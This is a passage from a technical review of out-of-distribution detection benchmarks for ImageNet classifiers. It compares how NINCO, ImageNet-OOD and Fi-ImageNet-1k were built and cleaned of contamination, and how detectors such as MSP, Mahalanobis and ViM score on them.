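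Their results for another network, an EfficientNetV2 without pretraining, show how contamination can hide a difference between detectors. On the full Species sample, MSP accepted 72.0% of the images and the Mahalanobis score 68.2%. After cleaning, the figures were 52.9% and 41.9%, so the gap grew from about 4 points to 11. These figures also show that the network accepted only 86% to 88% of the images with ImageNet objects, not 95%, perhaps because the objects are often small or partly hidden. A perfect detector would therefore score the 54% in the table only if it recognised those objects as reliably as the ones in ImageNet's own photographs.

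Cleaning OpenImage-O made almost no difference to the same network's results. MSP went from 53.2% to 54.3% and the Mahalanobis score from 30.8% to 31.0%.

Contaminated sets remain in use. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) follows OpenOOD, a widely used collection of tests in which SSB-hard and NINCO are "near" OOD sets, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's, and OpenImage-O, textures and iNaturalist are "far" ones.

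Dai and colleagues' method also assumes a different definition of what should be rejected. It splits an image into parts, classifies each part, and checks whether that combination of classes occurs in the training images. Their opening example is an ocean scene with a dog, which they count as a known class, and a shark, which they count as unknown. An ordinary classifier is 52.9% confident about the scene and theirs is 20.8% confident, which they present as an improvement. By Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition, the scene is ID because it contains a dog, so a monitor should accept it. A method that lowers the score of known objects in odd surroundings may benefit from contamination, because rejecting a test image counts as a success even if the image contains an unnoticed ImageNet object. Dai and colleagues report especially good results on SSB-hard, where about two images in five contain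 such an object. The comparison is worth repeating on a cleaned version of SSB-hard.

### How NINCO's makers chose and checked its images

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that a clean and difficult test set requires someone to look at every image. A program that could do the filtering would already be able to do the task being tested. They checked every image in their own test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

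NINCO's classes were chosen for variety and difficulty, since nobody can draw a random sample from everything a monitor might encounter. More than half (35) come from Species. The others include seven dishes from a set of food photographs, four objects from a nursing home, and newly collected classes such as fireworks and gramophones.

Each ImageNet class has several names, and these don't always mean the same thing. One class lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean orangutan only, so a Sumatran orangutan fits the first name but not the second. Bitterwolf and colleagues ruled that an OOD image must not fit any of a class's names, which excludes Sumatran orangutans from NINCO. They settled such cases with WordNet's definitions, dictionaries, iNaturalist's species records and Wikipedia.

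Next, they inspected the images one by one, with a vision transformer's top five classes shown as a reminder. They removed an image if any part of an ImageNet object was visible, or if they couldn't tell whether one was. They also removed images that didn't show the OOD object, such as iNaturalist's photographs of animal tracks. They relied on iNaturalist for species names and checked the other labels themselves. The final classes have between 31 and 176 images each.

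Besides NINCO, they published the 2,715 images that their audit found to be OOD, so that others can recompute scores on the older sets.

### Which detectors did well

For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues calculate FPR@95 separately for each class and average the 64 results, so a class with 31 images counts as much as one with 176. They tried up to eleven detectors on each of 26 classifiers. The table shows four detectors on a selection of networks. "Pretraining" means that the network was trained on another dataset before its final training on ImageNet-1K.

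| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy on ImageNet | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Full ImageNet | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 32.6% |
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% | 69.4% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 86.6% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Full ImageNet | 86.3% | 47.2% | 49.6% | 42.4% | 41.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 84.4% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 60.6% | 65.4% |
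| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT-300M | 86.8% | 63.2% | 87.4% | 68.7% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 80.4% | 72.4% | 85.9% | 69.5% | 78.6% |

ViT-B is a vision transformer, and the other three are convolutional networks. CLIP trains a network to match images with their captions. This EfficientNet used JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, through a method called noisy student.

The Mahalanobis score on the first ViT-B gave the best result of all, 27.5%. On other networks it was unreliable, and it beat MSP on only 15 of the 26. The relative Mahalanobis score did so on 22. It corrects the distance to the nearest class for how unusual the image is in general:

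R(x) = D(x) − D₀(x)

Here D(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and D₀(x) is the squared distance to the mean of all training images, using their overall spread. The detector accepts images with a low R(x), which are close to one class relative to their distance from the training set as a whole.

An average can also hide where an improvement comes from. On the best ViT-B, using the top logit instead of MSP lowered the mean from 51.9% to 37.8%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most of the gain was on the easier classes and that the hardest ones barely changed. They therefore recommend publishing results for every class.

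Rankings on NINCO also differed from those on older test sets. For the ViT-B, ViM was the best detector on the older sets and relative Mahalanobis was sixth, but on NINCO Mahalanobis came first and relative Mahalanobis second. With MSP as the detector, transformers with CLIP pretraining were the strongest networks on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt did better on NINCO. Removing contamination may have changed the rankings, but NINCO also has different classes, so the change can't be attributed to cleaning alone.

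### A doughnut is harder than a cactus

The results for single classes vary enormously. The table gives FPR@95 for the pretrained ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, each with two detectors.

| NINCO class | ViT-B, MSP | ViT-B, Mahalanobis | ConvNeXt-B, MSP | ConvNeXt-B, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 100.0% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Cat-faced spider | 90.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
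| Donuts | 81.0% | 84.0% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| Cupcakes | 77.5% | 35.0% | 81.2% | 11.2% |
| Gramophone | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| California pitcher plant | 23.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Mexican lime cactus | 13.0% | 0.0% | 32.0% | 3.0% |

Some of the classes that are hardest for networks would also be hard for most people. Networks mistake the fur seal for a sea lion and the cat-faced spider for a barn spider. They also mistake donuts for bagels, chicken quesadillas for burritos and spaghetti bolognese for carbonara. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider the food mistakes more obvious to a person, although they didn't test this on anyone. Few people could name a Mexican lime cactus, but the Mahalanobis score accepts none of its images as in-distribution with the ViT-B and only 3% with the ConvNeXt.

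The gramophones and cupcakes show how much an image's difficulty for a monitor can differ from its difficulty for the classifier. With the ConvNeXt, MSP rejects every gramophone, so the classifier isn't confident about any of them, but the Mahalanobis score from the same network accepts 87.5%. For cupcakes, MSP accepts 81.2% and the Mahalanobis score accepts 11.2%. A person would not predict either result from how hard the photographs look.

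A network with a high error rate may still be able to distinguish the animals it confuses. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the fur seal images on a transformer trained on all the classes of the full ImageNet, which include "fur seal". It chose that class for 92% of the images and "sea lion" for only 6%. The photographs contain enough information to tell the two apart, but training a classifier with a "sea lion" class and no "fur seal" class does little to make it use that information.

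### What pretraining changes

With MSP as the detector, FPR fell roughly linearly as a network's ImageNet accuracy rose, and pretrained networks had lower FPRs than others of similar accuracy. With each network's best detector, FPR was no longer related to accuracy. Networks without pretraining all did about equally well, and most of those pretrained on the full ImageNet did much better. For example, the BiT network pretrained this way had an accuracy of only 82.3%, but with ViM it reached an FPR of 40.7%, well below that of any network without pretraining.

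More data or higher accuracy wasn't enough for good OOD detection. The EfficientNet with JFT-300M had the highest accuracy in the table above, but its best result with any of the eleven detectors was 55.7% (lower is better). The CLIP transformer's best result was 49.1%. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that the kind of pretraining determines whether the features are useful for detecting OOD images.

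The objection to testing pretrained networks on ImageNet-O also applies to NINCO, because 55 of its 64 classes match classes in the full ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore reported results separately for the matching classes and the other nine. Pretraining improved the ViT-B's result with the Mahalanobis score from 60.6% to 26.8% on the matching classes and from 56.6% to 31.7% on the other nine (lower is better).

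So most of the gain remains even for classes that the pretraining labels didn't cover. The improvement is about nine points larger on the classes they did cover, so having seen those classes may have helped somewhat. But the comparison only weakens the objection, because there are just nine uncovered classes, and they include waffles, cupcakes and high heels, which could easily appear in pretraining photographs labeled as something else.

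### Detectors that accept a black image

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests", each with 400 artificial images of one simple kind, such as plain black, plain white, coloured stripes or random noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The researchers report the number of failures separately because an average over many classes would hide a very poor result on one of them.

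A person would easily recognise a plain black image as out-of-distribution, but the Mahalanobis score and ViM accepted all the black, white and grey images as in-distribution when they used a ConvNeXt without pretraining. MSP accepted none of them. ViM also accepted every white image when it used the pretrained ViT-B, even though it does well on NINCO with that network. The plain Mahalanobis score passed all 17 tests with the same ViT-B.

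ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed more than one of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. A simpler score, which uses only the angle between an image's features and the class means, did so on only seven. So the detectors that do best on photographs of unfamiliar animals are often the ones that accept a blank image. This matters in practice because a broken or covered camera can produce one.

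### Experts, labellers and the network's suggestions

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that researchers should inspect the images themselves rather than hand the work to students or an online marketplace. Researchers can look up every OOD class, spend time on difficult cases and apply one rule throughout. A labeller who has a few seconds to check ten thumbnails is unlikely to look up details such as whether elephant seals have external ears, which they lack.

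The contamination rates support this only in part. Graduate students who had memorised the classes chose the final images of ImageNet-O, yet its contamination rate is 20.2%. OpenImage-O's labellers saw ten classes at a time, and its rate is 4.9%. The two sets started from different images, so the rates don't give a fair comparison of the two groups, but they suggest that the procedure matters at least as much as expertise. NINCO should be cleaner than either. However, the people who built it also set the standard in the audit, so if they misread a class definition, the mistake would have affected both the dataset and the audit. With two independent labellers, such a mistake can at least show up as a disagreement.

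The remaining 4.9% in OpenImage-O hardly affects the score of a detector that accepts half of the images, but it becomes important as detectors improve. The pretrained transformer with ViM accepted 12.6% of OpenImage-O. If it accepted the images with hidden objects as often as ordinary ImageNet photographs, those images would account for 4.7 of the 12.6 points, more than a third of its apparent errors.

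Showing inspectors a model's predictions is a more serious worry. In NINCO the predictions were only a reminder, and inspectors were free to think of other classes, which wasn't the task in OpenImage-O. But people are more likely to overlook an object if nothing prompts them to look for it, so the objects left in NINCO would tend to be ones the transformer also missed. A similar network will score better for rejecting these images, while a later network that recognises the objects will score worse. Any such bias would favour the networks of 2023, and perhaps vision transformers in particular.

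The suggestions could also make an inspector doubt an image that might otherwise have passed as OOD, for example when the transformer proposes "sea lion" for an unfamiliar seal. Because inspectors had to drop doubtful images, wrong but plausible predictions may have led them to remove some that would have fooled a detector. The audit found at most 6.7% of images unclear in any set, which gives a rough idea of how many could be affected. The share could be higher in NINCO, because its makers looked for classes that resemble ImageNet's.

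A second group could estimate both effects by inspecting a sample of the original candidates, including the discarded ones, without seeing any predictions. ImageNet objects that only this group found would show what the reminders had caused the first group to miss. If only the first group had called an image unclear, that would show that the network's predictions had caused the doubt.

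## ImageNet-OOD, which removes classes that people cannot tell apart

OpenImage-O takes its photographs from Flickr, and NINCO takes its photographs mostly from iNaturalist, rather than from the searches used to build ImageNet. Checking the photographs for hidden ImageNet objects doesn't remove differences due to their source. Yang and colleagues objected that a detector could use these differences as a shortcut. If Flickr has more pictures with unusual textures or lettering, a detector that gives such pictures low scores will reject many Flickr pictures, whether or not they show a new class of object.

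Many detectors became known for their results on images from sources other than ImageNet. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) lists iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene collections Places and SUN as the original test sets of four well-known detectors. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes an ensemble of detectors, notes that "far" OOD sets also differ from ImageNet in appearance, which makes them easier to detect.

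Yang and colleagues released ImageNet-OOD in 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Its 31,807 images come from the full ImageNet, as ImageNet-O's do, so they should differ from ImageNet-1K images mainly in class. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from ImageNet-1K classes in 20% to 53% of the images they sampled from older datasets drawn from the full ImageNet. Most of the work on ImageNet-OOD therefore went into deciding which classes to leave out.

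### Semantic and visual ambiguity

Yang and colleagues describe two ways a class can be a bad choice for an OOD test. One is semantic ambiguity, where the class hierarchy leaves it unclear whether a concept lies outside ImageNet-1K. For instance, ImageNet-O has images from the class "pastry dough", and ImageNet-1K has a class called "dough". Classes with different names can also overlap, as "frozen dessert" includes "ice cream". WordNet doesn't record every such overlap. Images in the "herbivore" class include cattle, but WordNet places neither term above the other.

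Visual ambiguity occurs when two concepts are distinct but people can't reliably tell photographs of them apart. A viola is larger than a violin, but the difference is hard to judge unless the two are side by side, so some pictures labeled "viola" probably show violins. An aqualung is a scuba diver's breathing apparatus, and nearly all the pictures in the class "aqualung" show a diver wearing one.

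A viola is OOD because ImageNet-1K has a class for violins and none for violas. A monitor that accepts a viola is wrong, even if few people would notice. A picture of a diver wearing an aqualung, however, shows an ImageNet object whatever its label, so a monitor should accept it. Yang and colleagues removed both the viola and aqualung classes.

### From the full ImageNet to 637 classes

ImageNet-OOD draws its classes from a processed version of the full ImageNet. The 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes were removed first, along with every class above or below one of them in WordNet. Everything under "organism" was removed next, because WordNet sorts living things both by biological group and by everyday categories such as "herbivore", and doesn't connect the two reliably. This left 5,074 candidate classes.

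Yang and colleagues compared each ImageNet-1K class only with its sister classes, which share its direct parent in WordNet, because comparing each candidate with all 1,000 known classes would have meant more than five million pairs. The sisters of "microwave" include "food processor", "ice maker" and "hot plate", which are also directly under "kitchen appliance". Limiting the comparison to sisters reduced the candidates to 2,874 and the comparisons to 13,831 pairs. The researchers looked at example images for each pair and picked 1,000 classes that they could tell apart from their ImageNet-1K sisters.

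A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. It may treat a cat as one more animal, even though cat is a new class, so it is unclear whether a monitor should reject the cat. To avoid such cases, Yang and colleagues then widened each ImageNet-1K class as far as they could in WordNet without taking in another ImageNet-1K class, and dropped the candidates that fell inside a widened class. For example, "espresso maker" is the only ImageNet-1K class under "coffee maker", so it widens to cover all coffee makers, and a percolator no longer counts as new.

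Last, they examined the 1,000 remaining images closest to ImageNet-1K's validation images in a ResNet-50's features. They removed individual images and whole classes, including "aqualung". Their earlier comparison couldn't have caught that class, because it is a piece of equipment and the ImageNet-1K class it resembles is a person, so the two aren't sisters in WordNet.

Selecting the classes took 20 hours, or about five seconds per pair if the researchers looked at all 13,831 pairs. The final review took six hours, which is about 22 seconds per image for 1,000 images, but less than a second per image for the whole set. The detailed account therefore suggests that most images were not checked individually, although Rozumnyi and colleagues describe ImageNet-OOD as a set in which people inspected every image.

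Some ID images therefore probably remain in the dataset. The final list includes "tank engine", a kind of steam locomotive, and steam locomotive is an ImageNet-1K class. It also includes paella and bread knives, which people often photograph with a plate, another ImageNet-1K class. Yang and colleagues do not report a contamination rate.

### Telling a new class from a new appearance

Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. Besides MSP, the Mahalanobis score and ViM, the detectors were:

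- Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit.
- Energy, which adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm.
- Max-Cosine, which uses the angle between an image's features and the classifier's weights for each class.
- KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training images.
- ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before it computes a score.
- ASH-B, which sets most feature values to zero and the rest to one common value.

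Three sets of altered ImageNet objects test how these detectors respond to a change in appearance alone. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, such as cartoons, origami and tattoos. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches of all 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-C has ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. All of these images are in-distribution because they show known classes.

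The first experiment compared ImageNet-R with ImageNet-OOD. Renditions might be easier to detect simply because they lie further from ordinary photographs, so Yang and colleagues matched the two sets by distance. They measured each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They then divided each set into 100 groups of images at similar distances and used AUROC to measure how well a detector on a ResNet-50 separated each group from ImageNet-1K. A high AUROC for ImageNet-R means that the detector gives low scores to known objects because they look unusual.

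They then fitted a straight line for each detector and set:

AUROC = α + β × distance

The intercept α is the estimated AUROC at distance zero, and the slope β is the change in AUROC per unit of distance. The table gives the values that Yang and colleagues report, in percentage points.

| Detector | ImageNet-R: intercept | ImageNet-R: slope | ImageNet-OOD: intercept | ImageNet-OOD: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
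| MSP | 80.4 | 0.1 | 79.1 | 0.8 |
| Energy | 86.2 | 1.2 | 76.7 | 5.2 |
| ViM | 81.2 | 11.4 | 70.1 | 16.3 |
| ReAct | 73.8 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 51.5 |

MSP's two intercepts are about the same. The other three detectors have a clearly higher intercept for ImageNet-R, so they react more strongly to a strange rendition of a known object than to an ordinary photograph of an unknown one. The size of this gap depends on distance, however. ReAct's gap is 34 points at distance zero, but its two lines have such different slopes that the gap would disappear at a distance of about 0.93. The matching also relies on distances computed by one network, and a network trained on photographs may underestimate how unusual a cartoon is.

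A single photograph illustrates the same sensitivity. The ResNet-50 recognised an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, Energy, ViM and ReAct all scored the picture higher than at least 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on the ostrich. The classifier was still right, with 98% confidence, and MSP still scored the picture higher than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. That figure fell to 83.7% with Energy, 61.6% with ViM and 61.4% with ReAct. A ViM threshold that rejects two-thirds of ImageNet-OOD would therefore also reject the zoomed ostrich. One picture can't show how common such drops are.

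### Detectors on networks that have learned nothing

In another check, Yang and colleagues tested detectors on untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks have learned no classes, so a detector has no basis for separating known classes from new ones, and its AUROC should be about 50%.

With an untrained network, the seven detectors in this check behaved as expected on ImageNet-OOD. But they tended to reject heavily blurred ImageNet photographs as OOD, and to score noisy photographs and the renditions in ImageNet-R as more in-distribution than ordinary ImageNet images. Yang and colleagues saw the same problem with two other untrained architectures, except with ViM on one of them. Blur and noise change the size of the features even in a network with random weights, so a detector can respond to them when the network has learned nothing about classes.

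Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that ImageNet-OOD's images come from outside the collection behind ImageNet-1K and may therefore also look different. The untrained networks' AUROC near 50% on ImageNet-OOD suggests that any difference in simple properties like sharpness is small, though an untrained network may miss subtler differences. The check did not include OpenImage-O, where a score well above 50% would have been direct evidence of the shortcut.

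### How much the newer detectors gained

The main comparison tested trained networks, with ordinary ImageNet photographs as the ID images. The table gives AUROC averaged over the 13 networks, with the difference from MSP in brackets.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% (+1.2) | 80.7% (+0.9) |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% (+3.3) | 80.5% (+0.7) |
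| Energy | 87.6% (+3.0) | 79.9% (+0.1) |
| ViM | 88.9% (+4.3) | 79.8% (0.0) |
| ASH-B | 90.1% (+5.5) | 79.5% (−0.3) |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% (−8.6) | 64.8% (−15.0) |
| ReAct | 82.7% (−1.9) | 63.4% (−16.4) |
| KNN | 76.0% (−8.6) | 59.3% (−20.5) |

Five detectors beat MSP on OpenImage-O, by up to 5.5 points, but no detector in the same comparison beat it by even one point on ImageNet-OOD. Two further methods, ODIN and OpenMax, were tested on a single ResNet-50, and each gained 3.4 points over MSP on OpenImage-O and 1.0 to 1.2 points on ImageNet-OOD. Max-Logit's small gain on ImageNet-OOD came from giving higher scores to ImageNet photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, since it ranked the OOD images about where MSP did.

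Yang and colleagues also looked at the images on which MSP disagreed most with each of two newer detectors, ViM and ASH-B. ViM gave low scores to pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B gave low scores to pictures with text. The researchers found that OpenImage-O had more pictures that looked unlike ImageNet's, which could explain why ViM and ASH-B did well there.

### Whether a monitor should react to appearance

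A detector can be right to react to changes in appearance. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a detector ought to flag covariate shift because the shift can make a network unreliable. For example, a detector is right to reject a badly blurred image of an ostrich if the classifier would have labeled it a crane.

This defence applies only when the classifier is wrong, so Yang and colleagues also counted the images that the classifier labelled correctly but each detector would reject. They set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD.

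| Detector | ImageNet photographs rejected | ImageNet-C rejected | ImageNet-R rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-Logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

MSP discards more than half of the classifier's correct answers on the damaged photographs in ImageNet-C, and the newer detectors discard even more. ViM discards 32 percentage points more than MSP on these images, compared with only about four points more on ordinary photographs.

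The same weakness appears when the altered images are on the ID side of the test. ViM scored a sketch of a known object higher than an ImageNet-OOD photograph only 31.8% of the time, well below chance, while MSP did so 46.4% of the time. Researchers now call a test that mixes altered images into the ID side "full-spectrum" detection. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a version of ASH did best on such a test on ImageNet. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, too, ASH-B came closest to MSP on renditions and sketches.

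### What the exclusions do to difficulty

ImageNet-OOD excludes the pairs of classes that people confuse, all animals, and nearly all plants that aren't food, so one would expect it to be easy. Excluding animals would have removed the Galápagos fur seal and the cat-faced spider, two of the NINCO classes on which monitors performed worst.

Yet all nine detectors had a lower AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than on OpenImage-O. One reason may be that the search through sister classes filled the set with close relatives of ImageNet's classes. People can easily tell a food processor from a microwave, but both are boxy appliances on a kitchen counter. The set has also become easier, at least for some networks. In 2026 Rozumnyi and colleagues reported a best FPR@95 of 64.1% for a ResNet-50 and 18.8% for EVA02-L, which had been trained on labels from the full ImageNet.

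A test's absolute difficulty and whether it removes a shortcut are separate properties. Absolute difficulty depends on how many OOD images even the best detectors accept. A shortcut is a cue that helps a detector on one test set but has nothing to do with whether the class is new. Photographs of wrenches taken in the same way as ImageNet's would contain no clue about their source, yet every detector might still reject them. ImageNet-O comes from the same pool as ImageNet-OOD, so the source of its images can't easily explain ViM's large lead over MSP on it. That lead more likely reflects the adversarial filtering.

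Yang and colleagues argue that ImageNet-OOD removes the source shortcut, and that the newer detectors' lead disappears with it. Their experiments with renditions, blur and untrained networks show that detectors respond to appearance. They don't prove that this response produced the lead on OpenImage-O, because the two test sets also have different classes. Results on NINCO give some reason to doubt that it did. NINCO's images come from sources other than ImageNet, yet with a ResNet-50, ViM and the Mahalanobis score still did worse than MSP. So the lead can disappear even when the source differs, perhaps because both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD have classes that resemble ImageNet's. A cleaner experiment would collect Flickr photographs of ImageNet-OOD's own classes. If ViM beat MSP on those photographs but not on ImageNet-OOD's, the source would be responsible.

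Hidden ImageNet objects are a less likely explanation. If 20% of ImageNet-OOD were really ID and every detector scored those images like ordinary ImageNet photographs, each detector's AUROC on them would be about 50%. A true lead of 4.3 points would then shrink to 0.8 × 4.3, or 3.4 points, rather than to zero.

The choice of networks limits the result more. Yang and colleagues didn't test pretrained vision transformers, with which the Mahalanobis score easily beat MSP on NINCO. ImageNet-OOD also has no animals, so a similar gain on animals couldn't show up there. The finding that newer detectors add little to MSP therefore applies to the networks and detectors of 2023, and to classes that are mostly objects and food.

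ImageNet-OOD shows that many monitors still do badly on a test that leaves out the classes people confuse. Yang and colleagues report no detector scores for the classes they discarded, so it is unknown how much easier the omissions made the test. Suppose a monitor accepts 64% of the images in the 637 remaining classes, and that 200 of the discarded classes were truly OOD but so similar to known ones that it would accept 95% of their images. Putting those 200 classes back would raise its error rate to about 71%. Galil and colleagues, by contrast, kept lookalikes that an expert can tell apart. A trained musician with a ruler could likewise confirm which pictures in "viola" show violas.

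## Fi-ImageNet-1k, built from images that ImageNet's own labellers got wrong

ImageNet-OOD takes its images from the full ImageNet so that they resemble ImageNet-1K's. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for out-of-distribution (OOD) images inside ImageNet-1K itself. Some photographs in its validation set are labelled with one of the 1,000 classes but show nothing from any of them. They came through the same searches and human checks as the in-distribution (ID) photographs, so a monitor has little chance of detecting them by their source.

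The resulting test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, has only 655 images. The best monitor that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried accepts about half of them. Finding these images required re-examining the whole validation set, a task that another team from the same research group in Prague had finished a month earlier.

### Labelling 50,000 photographs again

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, to produce the new labels, called ReImageNet. The team included geology specialists, dog enthusiasts and car buffs, but no experts in telling similar wild species apart. They split the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven per group, so that nobody had to keep all 1,000 in mind.

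Before labelling anything, an annotator looked through the photographs in a class and wrote a definition that fitted them. The original workers had started with a definition and judged photographs against it. The new approach revealed classes whose photographs did not fit their names well. "Tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats known as oncillas, and tigers. A class meant for ears of grain contains mostly corn. The revised definitions matter for an OOD test because a photograph can fit a class's old definition but not its new one.

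For each photograph, the annotators saw boxes suggested by an object detector and the 20 classes that a version of CLIP ranked highest, with example pictures of each class. At first they had to label every object they could find. They zoomed in on shapes a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from the surroundings, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. Volkov and colleagues therefore changed the rule so that annotators label what stands out on first viewing, which should cover at least what a person notices within five seconds.

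Annotators pressed "Not sure" when they couldn't identify an object, and "None of ImageNet classes" when they found no known object. Their instructions were to prefer "Not sure" if they had any doubt.

A third of the photographs (33.3%) show objects from more than one class. About 12% have a wrong label. According to the published counts, 4,150 of these show an object from another class but not the labelled one, and 1,886 (3.8% of all the photographs) show no object from any class.

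These labels aren't final. In an earlier trial on 625 classes, reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators rechecked photographs where the AI model GPT-4o's answer differed from the new labels. They saw several candidate answers without knowing which came from a model. In roughly half of these cases, they switched to GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. Volkov and colleagues are now checking the whole set a second time and expect only minor changes.

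### Two counts that don't match

Rozumnyi and colleagues begin with 2,597 photographs that they say ReImageNet assigned to no class, which is 5.2% of the validation set rather than 3.8%. They count 2,123 marked "uncertain" and 474 marked as showing no ImageNet class.

Neither paper explains why 2,597 differs from 1,886. There are only 474 "none" verdicts, so the 1,886 can't be those alone unless the annotators changed many verdicts between the two counts. The annotation was still under revision, so the papers may have used different versions. An annotator who pressed "Not sure" could also still enter candidate classes, and one count may include such photographs while the other leaves them out.

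Either way, the 3.8% isn't a reliable estimate of what share of validation photographs are OOD. The second inspection confirmed 655, or 1.3%, as OOD and left many others undecided.

### Five kinds of evidence

One photograph in the set shows a Denison barb, a slender silver fish from the hill streams of southern India with a red line along its side. ImageNet's label for it is "electric ray", a flat, rounded sea fish. To decide whether it belonged in the test set, the annotators had five things to go on:

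- A description by GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-4o. It had to pick one of the 1,000 classes or reply that none fitted and name what it saw as precisely as it could.
- A reverse image search, which can lead to the page where a photograph first appeared.
- The original label, here "electric ray".
- The ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the photograph.
- The classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often substituted for the original label.

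The fourth lists classes that a model rates as similar, and the fifth lists classes that people have confused. The barb had to differ from every class on both lists.

Two annotators who knew all the classes and had experience of large labelling projects judged each photograph separately. They could label it OOD only if they could name the object and no object from any ImageNet class was visible. They labelled it ID if it showed a valid ImageNet object, and ambiguous if they couldn't settle on one name or the picture was too poor to judge. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they labelled the photograph ambiguous unless all three could agree.

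| ReImageNet's verdict | Confirmed OOD | Returned to ID | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 205 | 197 | 72 | 474 |
| Uncertain | 450 | 765 | 908 | 2,123 |
| Both | 655 | 962 | 980 | 2,597 |

The first row shows that even careful hand labelling can leave ImageNet objects in an OOD set. ReImageNet's annotators had training, written definitions and 20 suggested classes on the screen, and were supposed to choose "none" only when they had no doubt. Yet 42% of the photographs they labelled "none" contained an ImageNet object. Some of these objects may have been small ones that the first-viewing rule allowed them to skip. A rule that suits a classification test can therefore leave ID objects in an OOD test, where even a small object in the background counts.

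The two annotators in the second inspection worked separately but saw the same evidence, so a confident wrong answer from GPT-5.4 could have misled both. Rozumnyi and colleagues don't report how often the annotators disagreed, and they plan to release the photographs only after the paper is accepted, so outsiders can't check them yet.

A photograph also needed a name to be included, which favours things that a model or an image search can identify. The 980 ambiguous photographs count as neither ID nor OOD, so the published scores don't measure how a monitor would treat them.

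The 655 photographs show 522 different things, and 58% of them have an animal label. The annotators marked 358 as fine-grained, meaning that the object is closely related to the class it was labelled as, such as a tayra (a Latin American relative of the weasel) labelled "weasel" or a concert tuba labelled "French horn". The other 297 are "ordinary" images, where the connection is looser, such as a cloud-filled sky labelled "wool" or a small waterfall labelled "valley".

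### Harder than every earlier test set

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. They used the other 48,365 validation photographs, without the ambiguous ones, as the in-distribution images.

The best combination of classifier and detector had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. It paired DINOv3-7B with the relative Mahalanobis score, computed on feature vectors rescaled to the same length. DINOv3-7B is a very large network that learned its features from unlabelled photographs, with a single output layer then trained on ImageNet-1K. None of 22 other classifiers did better.

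Changing the detector helped surprisingly little. With EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers, the best of the 21 detectors accepted 65.0%, compared with 70.5% for maximum softmax probability (MSP). ASH-S, which is related to the detector that did best on OpenImage-O in the previous section, accepted 87.2%.

The table compares test sets for three of the networks. Each figure is the lowest FPR@95 among the 21 detectors. The last column uses the small samples from which Bitterwolf and colleagues removed every image with an ImageNet object.

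| Test set | ResNet-50 | DINOv3-7B | EVA02-L | EVA02-L, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 8.6% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 18.1% | 16.9% | – |
| ImageNet-O | 69.2% | 30.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 38.4% | 18.8% | – |
| SSB-hard | 73.1% | 51.4% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 63.7% | 49.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
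| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 63.7% | 53.0% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 64.4% | 65.0% | – |

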